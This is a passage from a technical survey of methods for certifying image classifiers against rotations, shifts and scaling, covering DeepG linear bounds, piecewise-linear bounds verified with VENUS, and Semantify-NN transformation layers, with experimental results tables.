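Splitting the range brings the lines together faster than it narrows an interval. For example, as the preimage moves along the diagonal between the two white pixels of the chequerboard, its value is 1 − 2t + 2t². Over the full range from t = 0 to 1, the best lines are flat and no better than the interval. Over the first tenth of the range, the value falls from 1 to 0.82, so the interval is 0.18 wide, but the best lines are only 0.005 apart. Inside an interpolation region, cutting the sub-range to a tenth of its width brings the lines roughly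 a hundred times closer, until the tolerance makes up most of the distance between them.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Balunović and colleagues prove that DeepG's lines approach the best linear bounds as the number of samples grows. Let (w*, b*) be the sound line with the smallest average gap, and let (w, b) be DeepG's finished line. For every δ > 0 there is a number of samples beyond which, with high probability,

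|L(w, b) − L(w*, b*)| < δ + ε.

The probability refers to the random choice of samples. An unlucky choice makes the line looser but never unsound. The theorem gives no formula for the required number of samples.

It concerns one pixel at a time and compares DeepG's line only with other lines. When the pixel-value function bends sharply, even the best linear bound can be loose. If the chequerboard image can shift by up to a whole pixel in both directions, the preimage can be anywhere in the cell. A sound lower plane is at most 0 at the two black corners, and therefore also at the centre, which lies halfway between them. Similarly, a sound upper plane is at least 1 at the two white corners and therefore at the centre. Averaged over the cell, the best planes are thus no tighter than the constants 0 and 1.

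Nor does a line with the smallest average gap necessarily give the best certificate. Suppose an image shifts sideways by t, from −1 to 1, and contains a row with the values 1, 0 and 1. The middle output pixel then has the value |t|. Another row has the values 0, 0.5 and 1, so its middle output pixel has the value 0.5 − 0.5t. Let the margin be the first of these pixels plus 1.6 times the second, minus 0.7, which comes to

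|t| − 0.8t + 0.1.

This is never below 0.1, so the network is safe. Every line through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1 is an optimal lower bound on |t|, with an average gap of 0.5. The flat line gives a margin of 0.1 − 0.8t, which falls to −0.7 at t = 1, so the proof fails. The proof succeeds with the line 0.8t, which gives a constant margin of 0.1. DeepG's objective doesn't include the network, so it has the same value for both lines. Splitting the range at t = 0 would solve the problem here, since |t| is linear on each side.

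### Certified rates in 2019

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on 100 test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used a convolutional network with three layers and 9,618 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network had four layers and 45,216 neurons. They trained a separate copy of each network for each transformation, on images transformed in the same way and with added pixel noise.

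For comparison, they extended the interval method of Singh and colleagues to the other transformations. Both methods used the same sub-ranges and the DeepPoly verifier. The interval method could divide each sub-range into as many slices as it could process in roughly DeepG's running time. The percentages in the table are out of the images the network classified correctly. An attack succeeded if at least one of 100 random transformations changed the network's answer.

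| Images | Largest transformation | Attacked | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST | Translation 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| MNIST | Shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 72.0 |
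| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling 20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shearing 2% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 54.4 |

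DeepG certified more images than interval bounds did in every test. The difference was clearest for the two-pixel translation, where DeepG certified 77% of the digits and interval bounds certified none. Interval bounds did best on transformations with a single parameter, which take little computation to split finely.

Images that were neither successfully attacked nor certified remained undecided. For CIFAR-10 rotations these were only 1.4% of the images, which left little room for improvement. For MNIST rotations they were 12.2%, even though digits are much easier to classify. The width of the sub-ranges is probably part of the reason. Cohen and colleagues used sub-ranges of 1 degree for CIFAR-10 but 6 degrees for MNIST in their own runs of DeepG, and they obtained the same two rates when these are expressed as shares of the correctly classified images. Two-thirds of the digits remained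 undecided under the combination of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness, where splitting the ranges of four parameters finely takes a lot of computation.

Some of the certification failures were due to DeepPoly's imprecision. Batten and colleagues later computed the same kind of linear bounds but passed them to a more exact verifier, which also used the fact that pixel values stay within their valid range. The certified rate rose from 87.8% to 90.8% for MNIST rotations, and from 54.2% to 65.0% for CIFAR-10 images under rotation and shearing.

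### Few samples, but a fine tolerance

Balunović and colleagues also measured how quickly the bounds approach the optimum, using rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling by up to 5%. They varied the number of samples and the tolerance, and measured the average distance between the lower and upper bounds:

| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average distance | Certified | Time to compute the bounds |
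|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

The first two rows differ only in tolerance. The finer tolerance adds a tenth of a second and raises the share of certified images from about half to nearly all. Even a distance of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 can matter, because the verifier may apply it to every pixel at once in the least favourable direction. The last row uses a hundred times as many samples as the second and a tolerance a thousand times finer. This raises the certified rate by only 1.7 percentage points and takes almost forty times as long. Cohen and colleagues later found no major improvement beyond ten samples for MNIST rotations.

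### Training on shifts and on noise

The networks in these tests had been trained on both transformed and noisy images. To see which kind of training mattered, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in six ways and tried to certify each version against translations of up to two pixels in each direction. They used three techniques, two of which were forms of noise training. Projected gradient descent (PGD) training searches for the small pixel changes that most increase the network's error and trains on the altered images. DiffAI, a method by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, trains the network on bounds that a verifier computes, to make later proofs easier. The third technique was to shift the training images randomly by up to four pixels.

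| Training | Accuracy | Attacked | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Random shifts | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% |
| PGD | 98.9% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| DiffAI | 98.4% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| PGD and random shifts | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| DiffAI and random shifts | 98.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% |

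Noise training alone hardly protects the network from real shifts, which still caused errors on about half the digits. But it makes a network trained on shifts much easier to certify, with PGD raising the certified rate from 46.5% to 77%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the enclosure acts on the network like noise in the pixel values. The shared parameter accounts for the shift itself, but each pixel can still vary independently between its two lines. A network that tolerates small independent pixel changes can tolerate this variation.

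Interval bounds certify a substantial share, 42%, only for the network trained with DiffAI and random shifts. That network is less accurate than the one trained with PGD, and DeepG's certification rate for it is also lower.

### Large networks and where the time goes

The two largest networks in the study were the CIFAR-10 classifiers ResNet-Tiny, with 312,000 neurons, and ResNet-18, with 558,000. Both have residual connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Balunović and colleagues certified them against rotations of up to 2 degrees.

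ResNet-Tiny, trained with PGD, had an accuracy of 83.8%. DeepG certified 91.1% of the correctly classified images, while interval bounds certified only 1.3%. On ResNet-18, trained with DiffAI, intervals did almost as well as DeepG, with 77.8% against 82.2%, but that network classified only 40.2% of images correctly. In 2019, certifying a large, accurate network under rotation required the linear bounds.

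Verification was also slow, averaging 528 seconds per image for ResNet-Tiny and 1,652 seconds for ResNet-18. Computing the linear bounds took only about 25 seconds per image, because the bounds don't depend on the size of the network.

These times are relevant to an objection from a reviewer of the paper by Balunović and colleagues. DeepG solves a linear program and runs a branch-and-bound search for every pixel and every sub-range, which seemed to the reviewer to require an extreme amount of computation. For one MNIST digit with ten sub-ranges, the lower and upper bounds together require 15,680 linear programs and as many searches. The reviewer suggested accepting a looser shift in the third step and splitting the parameter range further whenever the verifier failed. But each additional sub-range requires another run of the verifier. When a run takes minutes and the bounds take seconds,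 it is better to make the bounds as tight as possible first. Balunović and colleagues made a similar argument in their reply, which the reviewer accepted. A much faster verifier would weaken that argument and make the linear programs the bottleneck.

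## Piecewise-linear bounds and exact network verifiers

DeepG's results are loose for two reasons. A straight line cannot closely bound a pixel value that varies nonlinearly, and DeepPoly loosens the result further at every ReLU whose input sign it cannot determine. In 2024, Batten and colleagues addressed both problems with PWL (for "piecewise linear"), which bounds each pixel with several lines instead of one. It passes these bounds to VENUS, a verifier that represents every ReLU exactly.

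### Several lines on each side

For a pixel-value function G, the bounds have the form

max over j of (wⱼ·κ + bⱼ) ≤ G(κ) ≤ min over j of (w̄ⱼ·κ + b̄ⱼ),

where j runs from 1 to q, the number of pieces. Setting q = 1 gives DeepG's bounds, and making the lines flat as well gives intervals.

Take the pixel from the earlier example whose value is |t| as the image shifts by t, from −1 to 1. One straight line below this V-shaped curve leaves a large gap, but the two lines t and −t together follow it exactly. They also solve the problem of choosing a slope. The margin in that example was |t| − 0.8t + 0.1, and the proof failed with a flat lower line but succeeded with the line 0.8t. A linear program that contains both pieces finds a smallest margin of 0.1, at t = 0, so the proof succeeds. It does so by averaging the pieces:

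0.9·t + 0.1·(−t) = 0.8t.

The solver thus finds the slope that suits this network, even though the bounds were computed without considering the network. DeepPoly cannot do this because it replaces each pixel with a single line.

### The convex hull is the limit

Each piece adds one linear inequality, and a pixel value p must satisfy all of them at once. The allowed pairs (κ, p) form a convex set, because if two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point on the straight segment between them. Convexity makes the set easy for a solver to handle, but it limits how tight the bounds can get, since the set must contain every segment between two points of the curve. The smallest such set is the curve's convex hull, and Batten and colleagues note that their bounds approach it as the number of pieces grows.

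For the V-shaped curve, the hull is the triangle with corners at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which two lower pieces and a flat upper line describe exactly. It has half the area of the best enclosure with single lines. At t = 0 it still allows every value from 0 to 1, although the pixel is 0, and adding more pieces cannot narrow this range.

When the curve is smooth, the first extra piece brings most of the benefit. For example, the value along the white diagonal of the chequerboard is 1 − 2t + 2t². One line above this curve and one below enclose an area of 0.5. Adding a second lower piece reduces the area to 0.375, three-quarters of the way to the 0.333 that infinitely many pieces would give. Batten and colleagues used two pieces in all their experiments.

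A curve that goes up and down many times gains much less. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 1, starting and ending with 0. As the image shifts by ten pixels, the output pixel's value zigzags up and down. Its hull covers the whole band between 0 and 1 except for two small triangles at the ends, which together make up a tenth of the band's area.

Batten and colleagues measured this effect on real images as the percentage by which two pieces reduce the area that single lines enclose. The reduction kept growing up to 15 degrees for rotation, but peaked at a magnification of 1.25 for scaling. They explain that two pieces work best on a curve with a single sharp corner, because with many corners the pieces have to flatten to remain valid bounds at all of them.

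PWL bounds each pixel separately, so even the hulls of all the pixel curves together are looser than the smallest convex set around the transformed images. Suppose a second row contains the values 0, 1 and 0, so that its middle output pixel has the value 1 − |t|. This pixel and the V-shaped one always add up to 1. But at t = 0, each hull allows any value from 0 to 1, so both pixels could be black or both white. Splitting the range of t at 0 would remove these false images.

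### One linear program per piece

Ideally, one would choose all the pieces together to minimise the average gap between the bound and the curve. This is hard because each piece affects the bound only where it is the highest line, which depends on the other pieces. Batten and colleagues instead divide the parameter range into q sub-domains in advance and assign one piece to each. Unlike the sub-ranges in splitting, these sub-domains are used only to compute the bounds, and the verifier still runs once for the whole range.

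A separate linear program, like DeepG's, then fits each piece. It minimises the average gap between the line and the curve over the samples in that piece's sub-domain, but keeps the line below the curve at every sample in the whole range. Without that constraint, a line could rise above the curve outside its own sub-domain, and the maximum of the lines would no longer be a lower bound there.

The pixel (5, 1), with the five samples from the DeepG example, shows how this works for an upper bound. The best single upper line is 1.02 − 0.25φ. It touches the second and third samples but is 0.41 too high at the last one. Cutting the range at the middle sample, 0.4 radians, and solving a linear program for each side gives the bound

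min(1.02 − 0.25φ, 1.665 − 1.75φ).

This is exact at four of the samples and 0.015 too high at the other, so the average gap falls from 0.105 to 0.003. A second piece would not improve the lower bound, because the samples curve downwards and the line through the first and last is already the best.

*Proposition 1* in the paper states the price of fixing the sub-domains. Let β* be the smallest average gap that q pieces can achieve at the samples when chosen together, and let βⱼ be the contribution of piece j when the sub-domains are fixed. Then

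β₁ + β₂ + … + β_q ≥ β*,

with equality for at least one choice of sub-domains. The proof takes the best set of pieces and uses the regions in which each of them is the highest line. That doesn't help to find the sub-domains in practice, since one would need to know the best pieces already.

A poorly chosen split point can make one piece redundant. If the image with the V-shaped curve shifts only from −0.25 to 1, cutting the range in half puts the corner inside the left sub-domain. Most of that sub-domain lies to the right of the corner, so the linear programs for both halves return the same line, t, and the bound is 0.5 too low at the left end.

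Batten and colleagues use a rule of thumb to place the cut. They first compute a single line above the curve and a single line below it. For the lower bound, they cut at the sample furthest below the upper line, and for the upper bound, at the sample furthest above the lower line. In the V-shaped example, the upper line is 0.4 + 0.6t and the curve is furthest below it at t = 0, where the corner is. For the pixel (5, 1), the curve is furthest above DeepG's lower line at 0.4, which is the cut used earlier.

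### Shifting the pieces

The pieces are valid only at the samples, so PWL bounds the largest violation and shifts them, as DeepG does. For a lower bound, the violation at κ is

f(κ) = max over j of (wⱼ·κ + bⱼ) − G(κ).

This function has more kinks than DeepG's because the bound also changes slope wherever two of its pieces meet. PWL handles the pixel's kinks one interpolation region at a time. It avoids the bound's kinks by searching each piece only where that piece is highest, so the bound is a straight line within each search. Batten and colleagues report that bounding the Lipschitz constant therefore takes no longer than for a single line.

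With two parameters, the path from one parameter setting to another can run along a kink, for example when a vertical shift keeps the preimage exactly on a grid line. The ordinary derivative then doesn't exist anywhere on the path. *Proposition 3* covers this case with a lemma by Jordan and Dimakis that bounds the slope along such a path by the steepest slope at the points where the function is differentiable.

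All the pieces move by the same amount, which must be the largest violation found plus the search tolerance for the result to be sound, as in DeepG. Separate shifts would be risky because a piece that moved down less than its neighbour could become the highest line in a region where it had not been checked.

### Every ReLU as an on/off choice

VENUS translates the verification problem into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a linear program in which some of the variables can only be 0 or 1. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, describe the encoding. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −2 and 2, it consists of four inequalities and a binary variable δ:

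y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2δ, y ≤ z + 2(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, the inequalities force y to equal z, and if δ is 0, they force y to be 0. The encoding is exact because δ must be 0 or 1. If the solver lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities together allow y to be at most 0.5z + 1, which is DeepPoly's upper line. A ReLU whose input never changes sign doesn't need a binary variable.

The input set must have flat sides, as PWL's does. Each pixel is a variable with one inequality per piece, and all the pixels share the variable κ, which spans the parameter range. This adds no binary variables, because every inequality has to hold. Describing a bent curve exactly would require binary variables to select which part of the curve applies. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, tried to encode interpolation itself this way and found the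 number of binary variables "overwhelming". They encoded whole-pixel shifts exactly, with one binary variable per shift, and covered sub-pixel shifts with a ball of independent pixel changes.

A solution to the finished program is an image in the set for which some rival class scores at least as high as the correct one. If there is no solution, the network classifies every image in the set correctly. The solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Then it fixes the variables one at a time to 0 or 1 and discards any branch that has no solution. In the worst case, each additional binary variable doubles the number of combinations to check.

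VENUS reduces this search by detecting dependencies between ReLUs. Suppose a neuron's input is the output of one ReLU minus the output of another. If the second ReLU is off, its output is 0, so the input cannot be negative and the neuron's own ReLU must be on. Each such rule eliminates one of the four on/off combinations of a pair, and therefore a quarter of all combinations. Botoeva and colleagues tested VENUS on 100 MNIST digits with independent pixel changes of up to 0.05 and a network with 1,024 hidden neurons. The plain encoding solved 98 cases in a total of 13,555 seconds. With dependencies, splitting and a tighter formulation of the ReLUs, VENUS solved all 100 in 5,953 seconds.

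### Results with one run per image

Batten and colleagues compared single-line bounds with two-piece bounds by giving both to VENUS. They used 50 random MNIST test images and three networks, of which two were fully connected, with two and six layers of 256 ReLUs each, and one was convolutional, with two layers. They did not split the parameter range, so each image required a single run, with a limit of 30 minutes. The percentages below are shares of all 50 images, so one image counts for 2%. The paper gives no units for shearing and translation.

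| Network | Transformation | Verified, lines | Verified, PWL | Falsified, lines | Falsified, PWL | Time, lines | Time, PWL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 layers | Rotation 5° | 26% | 28% | 74% | 72% | 0.7 s | 3.7 s |
| 2 layers | Shearing 0.2 | 20% | 26% | 80% | 74% | 1.2 s | 12 s |
| 2 layers | Scaling 1.1 | 24% | 24% | 76% | 76% | 1.1 s | 51 s |
| 2 layers | Translation 0.1 | 16% | 16% | 84% | 84% | 11 s | 54 s |
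| 6 layers | Rotation 15° | 0% | 2% | 12% | 32% | 1,602 s | 1,253 s |
| 6 layers | Shearing 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 1,591 s | 778 s |
| 6 layers | Scaling 1.3 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 78% | 1,404 s | 727 s |
| 6 layers | Translation 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 26% | 74% | 1,397 s | 648 s |
| Convolutional | Rotation 10° | 20% | 48% | 2% | 0% | 1,447 s | 1,044 s |
| Convolutional | Shearing 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1,548 s | 1,044 s |
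| Convolutional | Scaling 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 4% | 4% | 1,750 s | 1,663 s |
| Convolutional | Translation 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 1,767 s | 1,397 s |

Piecewise-linear bounds helped most on the convolutional network, where they more than doubled the share of images verified for rotation and raised it from zero to about a third for translation. The average times are close to the limit of 1,800 seconds, so many runs must have ended without an answer. For rotation, 78% of the images remained undecided with single lines and 52% with two pieces.

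On the two-layer network, bounds with two pieces verified one more image for rotation, three more for shearing, and no more for the other two transformations. Batten and colleagues give two reasons for the small gains. This network is the least robust, so they tested it only on small transformations, where the pixel curves are almost straight. Looseness in the input also grows from layer to layer, so it matters less when there are only two. The extra inequalities made these runs up to 46 times slower. On the larger networks, PWL was faster despite the extra inequalities, because the tighter set lets the solver discard branches earlier.

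### A counterexample may not be a rotated image

Although VENUS is complete, its counterexample may be an image in the enclosure that no rotation produces. One can check by rotating the original digit by the angle in the solution and running the network on the result. If the network misclassifies the rotated digit, it is a real counterexample; otherwise, the case is still undecided.

Batten and colleagues write that the falsified cases have a "valid" counterexample, but they don't explain what makes it valid or describe a check like this. The results for the two-layer network suggest that at least some of the counterexamples were not real. VENUS decided every image for that network, falsifying 80% under shearing with single lines and 74% with PWL. If both tests used the same 50 images, as the design of the comparison implies, then VENUS falsified three images with single lines and proved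 them safe with PWL. The proof covers every sheared version of those images, so the counterexamples found with single lines cannot have been sheared digits. The same reasoning applies to one image under rotation.

This also affects the results for the six-layer network. Batten and colleagues attribute the larger number of counterexamples there to PWL's tighter bounds. Shrinking a set cannot add counterexamples to it, so the tighter bounds probably helped the solver find more of them within the half hour. Without a check on the actual digits, it isn't clear how many of the 68% falsified under shearing show a real weakness in the network.

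Kouvaros and Lomuscio had a stronger basis for their counterexamples to robustness under whole-pixel shifts, because their program represents those shifts exactly. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, it determined whether the network was robust on 63 of 100 correctly classified digits, taking at most 200 seconds for each. The network, which they had not trained on shifted images, was not robust on any of those 63.

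### The verifier's share of the gain

Batten and colleagues also repeated two of DeepG's tests, this time splitting the ranges into ten sub-ranges for the MNIST rotation and four for the CIFAR-10 combination.

| Test | Lines, DeepPoly | Lines, VENUS | PWL, VENUS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2° and shearing 2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

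On CIFAR-10, replacing the verifier added 10.8 percentage points, and piecewise-linear (PWL) bounds added only one more. The MNIST percentages correspond to 86, 89 and 91 of the 98 correctly classified digits, so the new verifier added three digits and the PWL bounds added two. Batten and colleagues attribute the small gain from PWL bounds on CIFAR-10 to the small sub-ranges, in which the curves bend little. PWL bounds were again somewhat faster than single lines, taking 28 seconds per image instead of 38 on MNIST and 205 instead of 240 on CIFAR-10.

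The CIFAR-10 percentages may have different denominators. DeepG's 54.2% corresponds to 39 of 72 correctly classified images, but no whole number out of 72 gives 65.0% or 66.0%, though both would fit a total of 100. If Batten and colleagues divided by all 100 images, the verifier contributed even more than it appears.

Part of the improvement with VENUS also comes from the pixel-value limits that Batten and colleagues added, which act as additional flat pieces. For example, the upper line 1.02 − 0.25φ exceeds 1 at the smallest angles, and the limit cuts off that part. The "single lines" in the second column are therefore already simple piecewise-linear bounds.

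Batten and colleagues argue for PWL on the grounds that using more pieces and fewer sub-ranges makes sense when each run of the verifier is slow, although Cohen and colleagues later did better on the MNIST rotations with single lines and finer splitting. Network size is the harder problem for PWL. The convolutional network in the 50-image test has only two layers, yet VENUS averaged more than 17 minutes per image for every transformation. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021) describes how to use dependencies to divide the search into sub-problems with fewer binary choices, but Cohen and colleagues still judge that PWL does not scale to networks for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

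Two researchers who worked on both VENUS and PWL have since tried a different approach for large networks. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, 2025) search the transformation parameters directly for the worst case, using an estimated limit on how quickly the result can change. Their method handles networks as large as ResNet-152 on ordinary photographs, but it is provably sound only under certain conditions, because the search can miss the worst case if the estimate is too low.

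## Writing the transformation as layers of the network

The methods so far compute an enclosure of the rotated images and then pass it to a network verifier. The enclosure isn't strictly necessary, because turning an angle into a rotated image is a fixed calculation that one can write as layers in front of the classifier. The combined network takes an angle as input and returns the class scores. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, call their version of this idea Semantify-NN.

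If g is the transformation and f is the classifier, the longer network computes h(κ) = f(g(κ)). The claim to prove is the same as before, but it now involves only h.

The original image's pixel values become constants inside the transformation layers instead of inputs, so every image has its own version of h. The input set becomes very simple, because a range of angles is an interval, which is a ball in the maximum norm with one dimension instead of 784. A verifier designed for independent pixel changes can handle this set without modification, as long as it has linear bounds for each function in the new layers.

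### Transformations that fit well

Some transformations add little or nothing for the verifier to approximate. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes a benchmark on bias fields, which are smooth changes in brightness across an image. A bias field is linear in its 16 parameters, so a single fully connected layer before the classifier can represent it without adding a nonlinear function.

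Changes of contrast and brightness need one layer of ReLUs. If the contrast changes by c and the brightness by b, a pixel with the value p becomes z = (1 + c)p + b, cut off at 0 and 1. Mohapatra and colleagues write this as

ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

Because p is a constant, z is linear in the two parameters.

Shifts in one direction would fit just as well under bilinear interpolation. In the earlier example of a row with the values 0, 1 and 0.2, the output pixel's value as the preimage slides a distance t along the row is

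ReLU(t) − 1.8·ReLU(t − 1).

All the pixels have their kinks at the same whole-pixel shifts, so the entire image can share one ReLU per whole pixel of the range. A complete verifier for ReLU networks, such as VENUS, could then prove or disprove the original claim, and any counterexample it returned would be an actual shift. Rotation is much harder to encode as layers.

### The rotation layer

For an output pixel (i, j) and an angle θ, Semantify-NN first computes the preimage

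i′ = i cos θ − j sin θ, j′ = j cos θ + i sin θ.

It then applies the distance-based rule of Singh and colleagues, so an original pixel (k, l) at a distance r from the preimage gets the weight

m(θ) = max(0, 1 − r) / (sum of max(0, 1 − r) over all the original pixels).

The denominator is necessary because the unscaled weights don't generally add up to one. The results differ slightly from those of bilinear interpolation. If the preimage lies a quarter of the way across a cell and a quarter of the way up, the bilinear weights of the four corners are 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06. The distance-based weights are 0.61, 0.20, 0.20 and 0, because the far corner is 1.06 units away. A single white pixel in that corner therefore has a faint effect only under bilinear interpolation. The two rules agree at the centre of a cell and along its edges.

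Bilinear interpolation can also take the form of a layer. The weight of the pixel (k, l) is then

max(0, 1 − |k − i′|) · max(0, 1 − |l − j′|),

which requires a product but no square root and no division.

### Exact layers, approximate verification

At any single angle, the encoding is exact because the layers output the correctly rotated image. DeepG's linear bounds, by contrast, always admit some images that no rotation produces. But a verifier must cover a whole range of angles at once, and an incomplete verifier does this by replacing each nonlinear function in the layers with a pair of linear bounds. Those bounds also admit images that no rotation produces, so the final certificate can be looser than one from DeepG, which bounds the final pixel value directly.

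For example, as the angle goes from 0 to 5.7 degrees, the preimage of an output pixel ten units to the right of the centre moves almost straight up by one unit, from one original pixel to the next. It also drifts 0.05 units to the left, which can be ignored here. Let s be the distance it has moved, from 0 to 1. If both original pixels are white, the output pixel is white at every angle.

The sine and cosine cause hardly any loss, because they are nearly straight over such a short range. The trouble starts with the distance. The verifier computes it as the square root of s², which is simply s, but it bounds the square and the root separately:

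s − 0.25 ≤ s² ≤ s,

s² ≤ √(s²) ≤ s² + 0.25.

Chaining these bounds leaves the distance anywhere between s − 0.25 and s + 0.25. The error then passes through the remaining operations:

| Quantity | True value | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the lower pixel | s | s − 0.25 to s + 0.25 |
| Unscaled weight of the lower pixel | 1 − s | 0.75 − s to 1.25 − s |
| Unscaled weight of the upper pixel | s | s − 0.25 to s + 0.25 |
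| Sum of the weights | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Output value, dividing the ranges | 1 | 0.33 to 3 |

Capping the value at 1 still allows the pixel to be two-thirds of the way to black. A more careful division rule can recover some of the lost precision, since the numerator and denominator contain the same weights, but it can't recover the precision lost in the distances. DeepG's lower and upper bounds would both be flat lines at 1, to within its tolerance. Bilinear layers would also work well here, because the weights 1 − s and s are linear as long as the preimage stays between the same two pixels.

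Semantify-NN avoids these intermediate losses by treating the finished weight m(θ), denominator included, as a single activation function of the angle, but it still bounds each weight separately. In the example, if the angle ranges from −5.7 to 5.7 degrees, s runs from −1 to 1 and the preimage passes three white pixels. The middle pixel's weight rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its best linear bounds are 0 and 1. The outer pixels' weights are bounded above by (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The three upper bounds add up to 2 and the lower bounds add up to 0 at best, although the output pixel is always white.

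Over a wide range of angles, each weight is zero almost everywhere, with one narrow spike where the preimage passes the pixel. A pair of straight lines fits such a spike poorly. Mohapatra and colleagues found the bounds very loose even over 2 degrees. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) also judge that carrying bounds through an image transformation often gives loose or uninformative results, and they use DeepG's bounds instead.

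### Splitting inside one verification run

The obvious remedy is to split the parameter range and run the verifier on each piece, which Mohapatra and colleagues call explicit splitting. For rotation, they estimate that it would take about 40,000 pieces to get good results, each with its own run. They therefore add what they call implicit splitting, which works layer by layer within a single run:

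1. Cut the range of angles into slices.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, compute the range of its input separately for every slice.
3. Merge these ranges into one interval, and fit the neuron's pair of lines to it.
4. Use the same lines for all the slices when moving on to the following layer.

Building the matrices that hold the linear bounds takes the most computation in a run. With shared lines, the verifier builds these matrices once instead of once per slice.

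Implicit splitting resembles the batching of Singh and colleagues, but they merged the slices into one box of images before DeepPoly started. For the thin stroke, whose two changing pixels always add up to 1, that box allows any sum from 0 to 2. With ten slices, implicit splitting computes the sum separately in each slice and merges only the results. Each slice gives the interval [0.9, 1.1], so the merged interval is also [0.9, 1.1].

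Adding more slices, however, never makes a single run exact. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one run certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of them. This is because a linear layer maps the average of two images to the average of their outputs. If two numbers lie in an interval, so does their average, and if two points lie between a neuron's bounding lines, so does the point halfway between them. The same argument applies to each layer in turn.

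Mohapatra and colleagues show two rotated copies of a 3 whose average looks like an 8. If the network correctly classifies that average as an 8, no single run of this kind can certify both copies as a 3. A wide range of angles therefore needs explicit splitting as well, however finely one slices it.

An experiment on ten MNIST digits and a fully connected network shows how the two kinds of splitting interact. The table gives the average angle, in degrees, up to which the proof succeeded:

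| Range covered by one run | 1 slice | 5 slices | 10 slices | 20 slices |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5° | 0.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 1° | 0.0 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 50.2 |
| 2° | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 3° | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

The width of a slice seems to matter more than the width of the run. Slices of 0.1 degrees gave an average of 40.0 degrees whether a run covered 0.5, 1 or 2 degrees. The width of the run begins to matter at 3 degrees, where twenty slices of 0.15 degrees averaged only 30.0 degrees, compared with 40.0 for slices of the same width in runs of 1.2 and 1.5 degrees. With only ten images, though, a single image can move the average by several degrees.

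### How far the certificates reach

In the main experiments, Mohapatra and colleagues used 200 random test images per network from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They report the average certified angle rather than a certified rate. For comparison, they searched a fine grid of angles for the first one that fooled the network. The true limit lies between the certified angle and the angle found by this search.

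| Network | One run, 1 slice | One run, 10 slices | Runs of 0.5°, 100 slices each | Attack succeeds at |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, fully connected, 2 layers | 0.63° | 2.52° | 46.24° | 51.42° |
| The same, trained on pixel noise | 1.38° | 2.87° | 45.49° | 46.02° |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.17° | 0.65° | 43.33° | 48.00° |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 5 layers | 0.006° | 0.033° | 14.81° | 37.53° |
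| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 5 layers | 0.008° | 0.042° | 10.65° | 30.81° |
| GTSRB, fully connected, 4 layers | 0.04° | 0.21° | 31.53° | 33.43° |

The layers alone certify very little rotation unless the range of angles is split into slices. For LeNet, a single run without slices certifies a sixth of a degree, and splitting increases that about 250 times. The final certificates for the digits and traffic signs are close to the attack results, so a tighter method could add little. On CIFAR-10, the certified angle is less than half the angle at which the attack succeeds.

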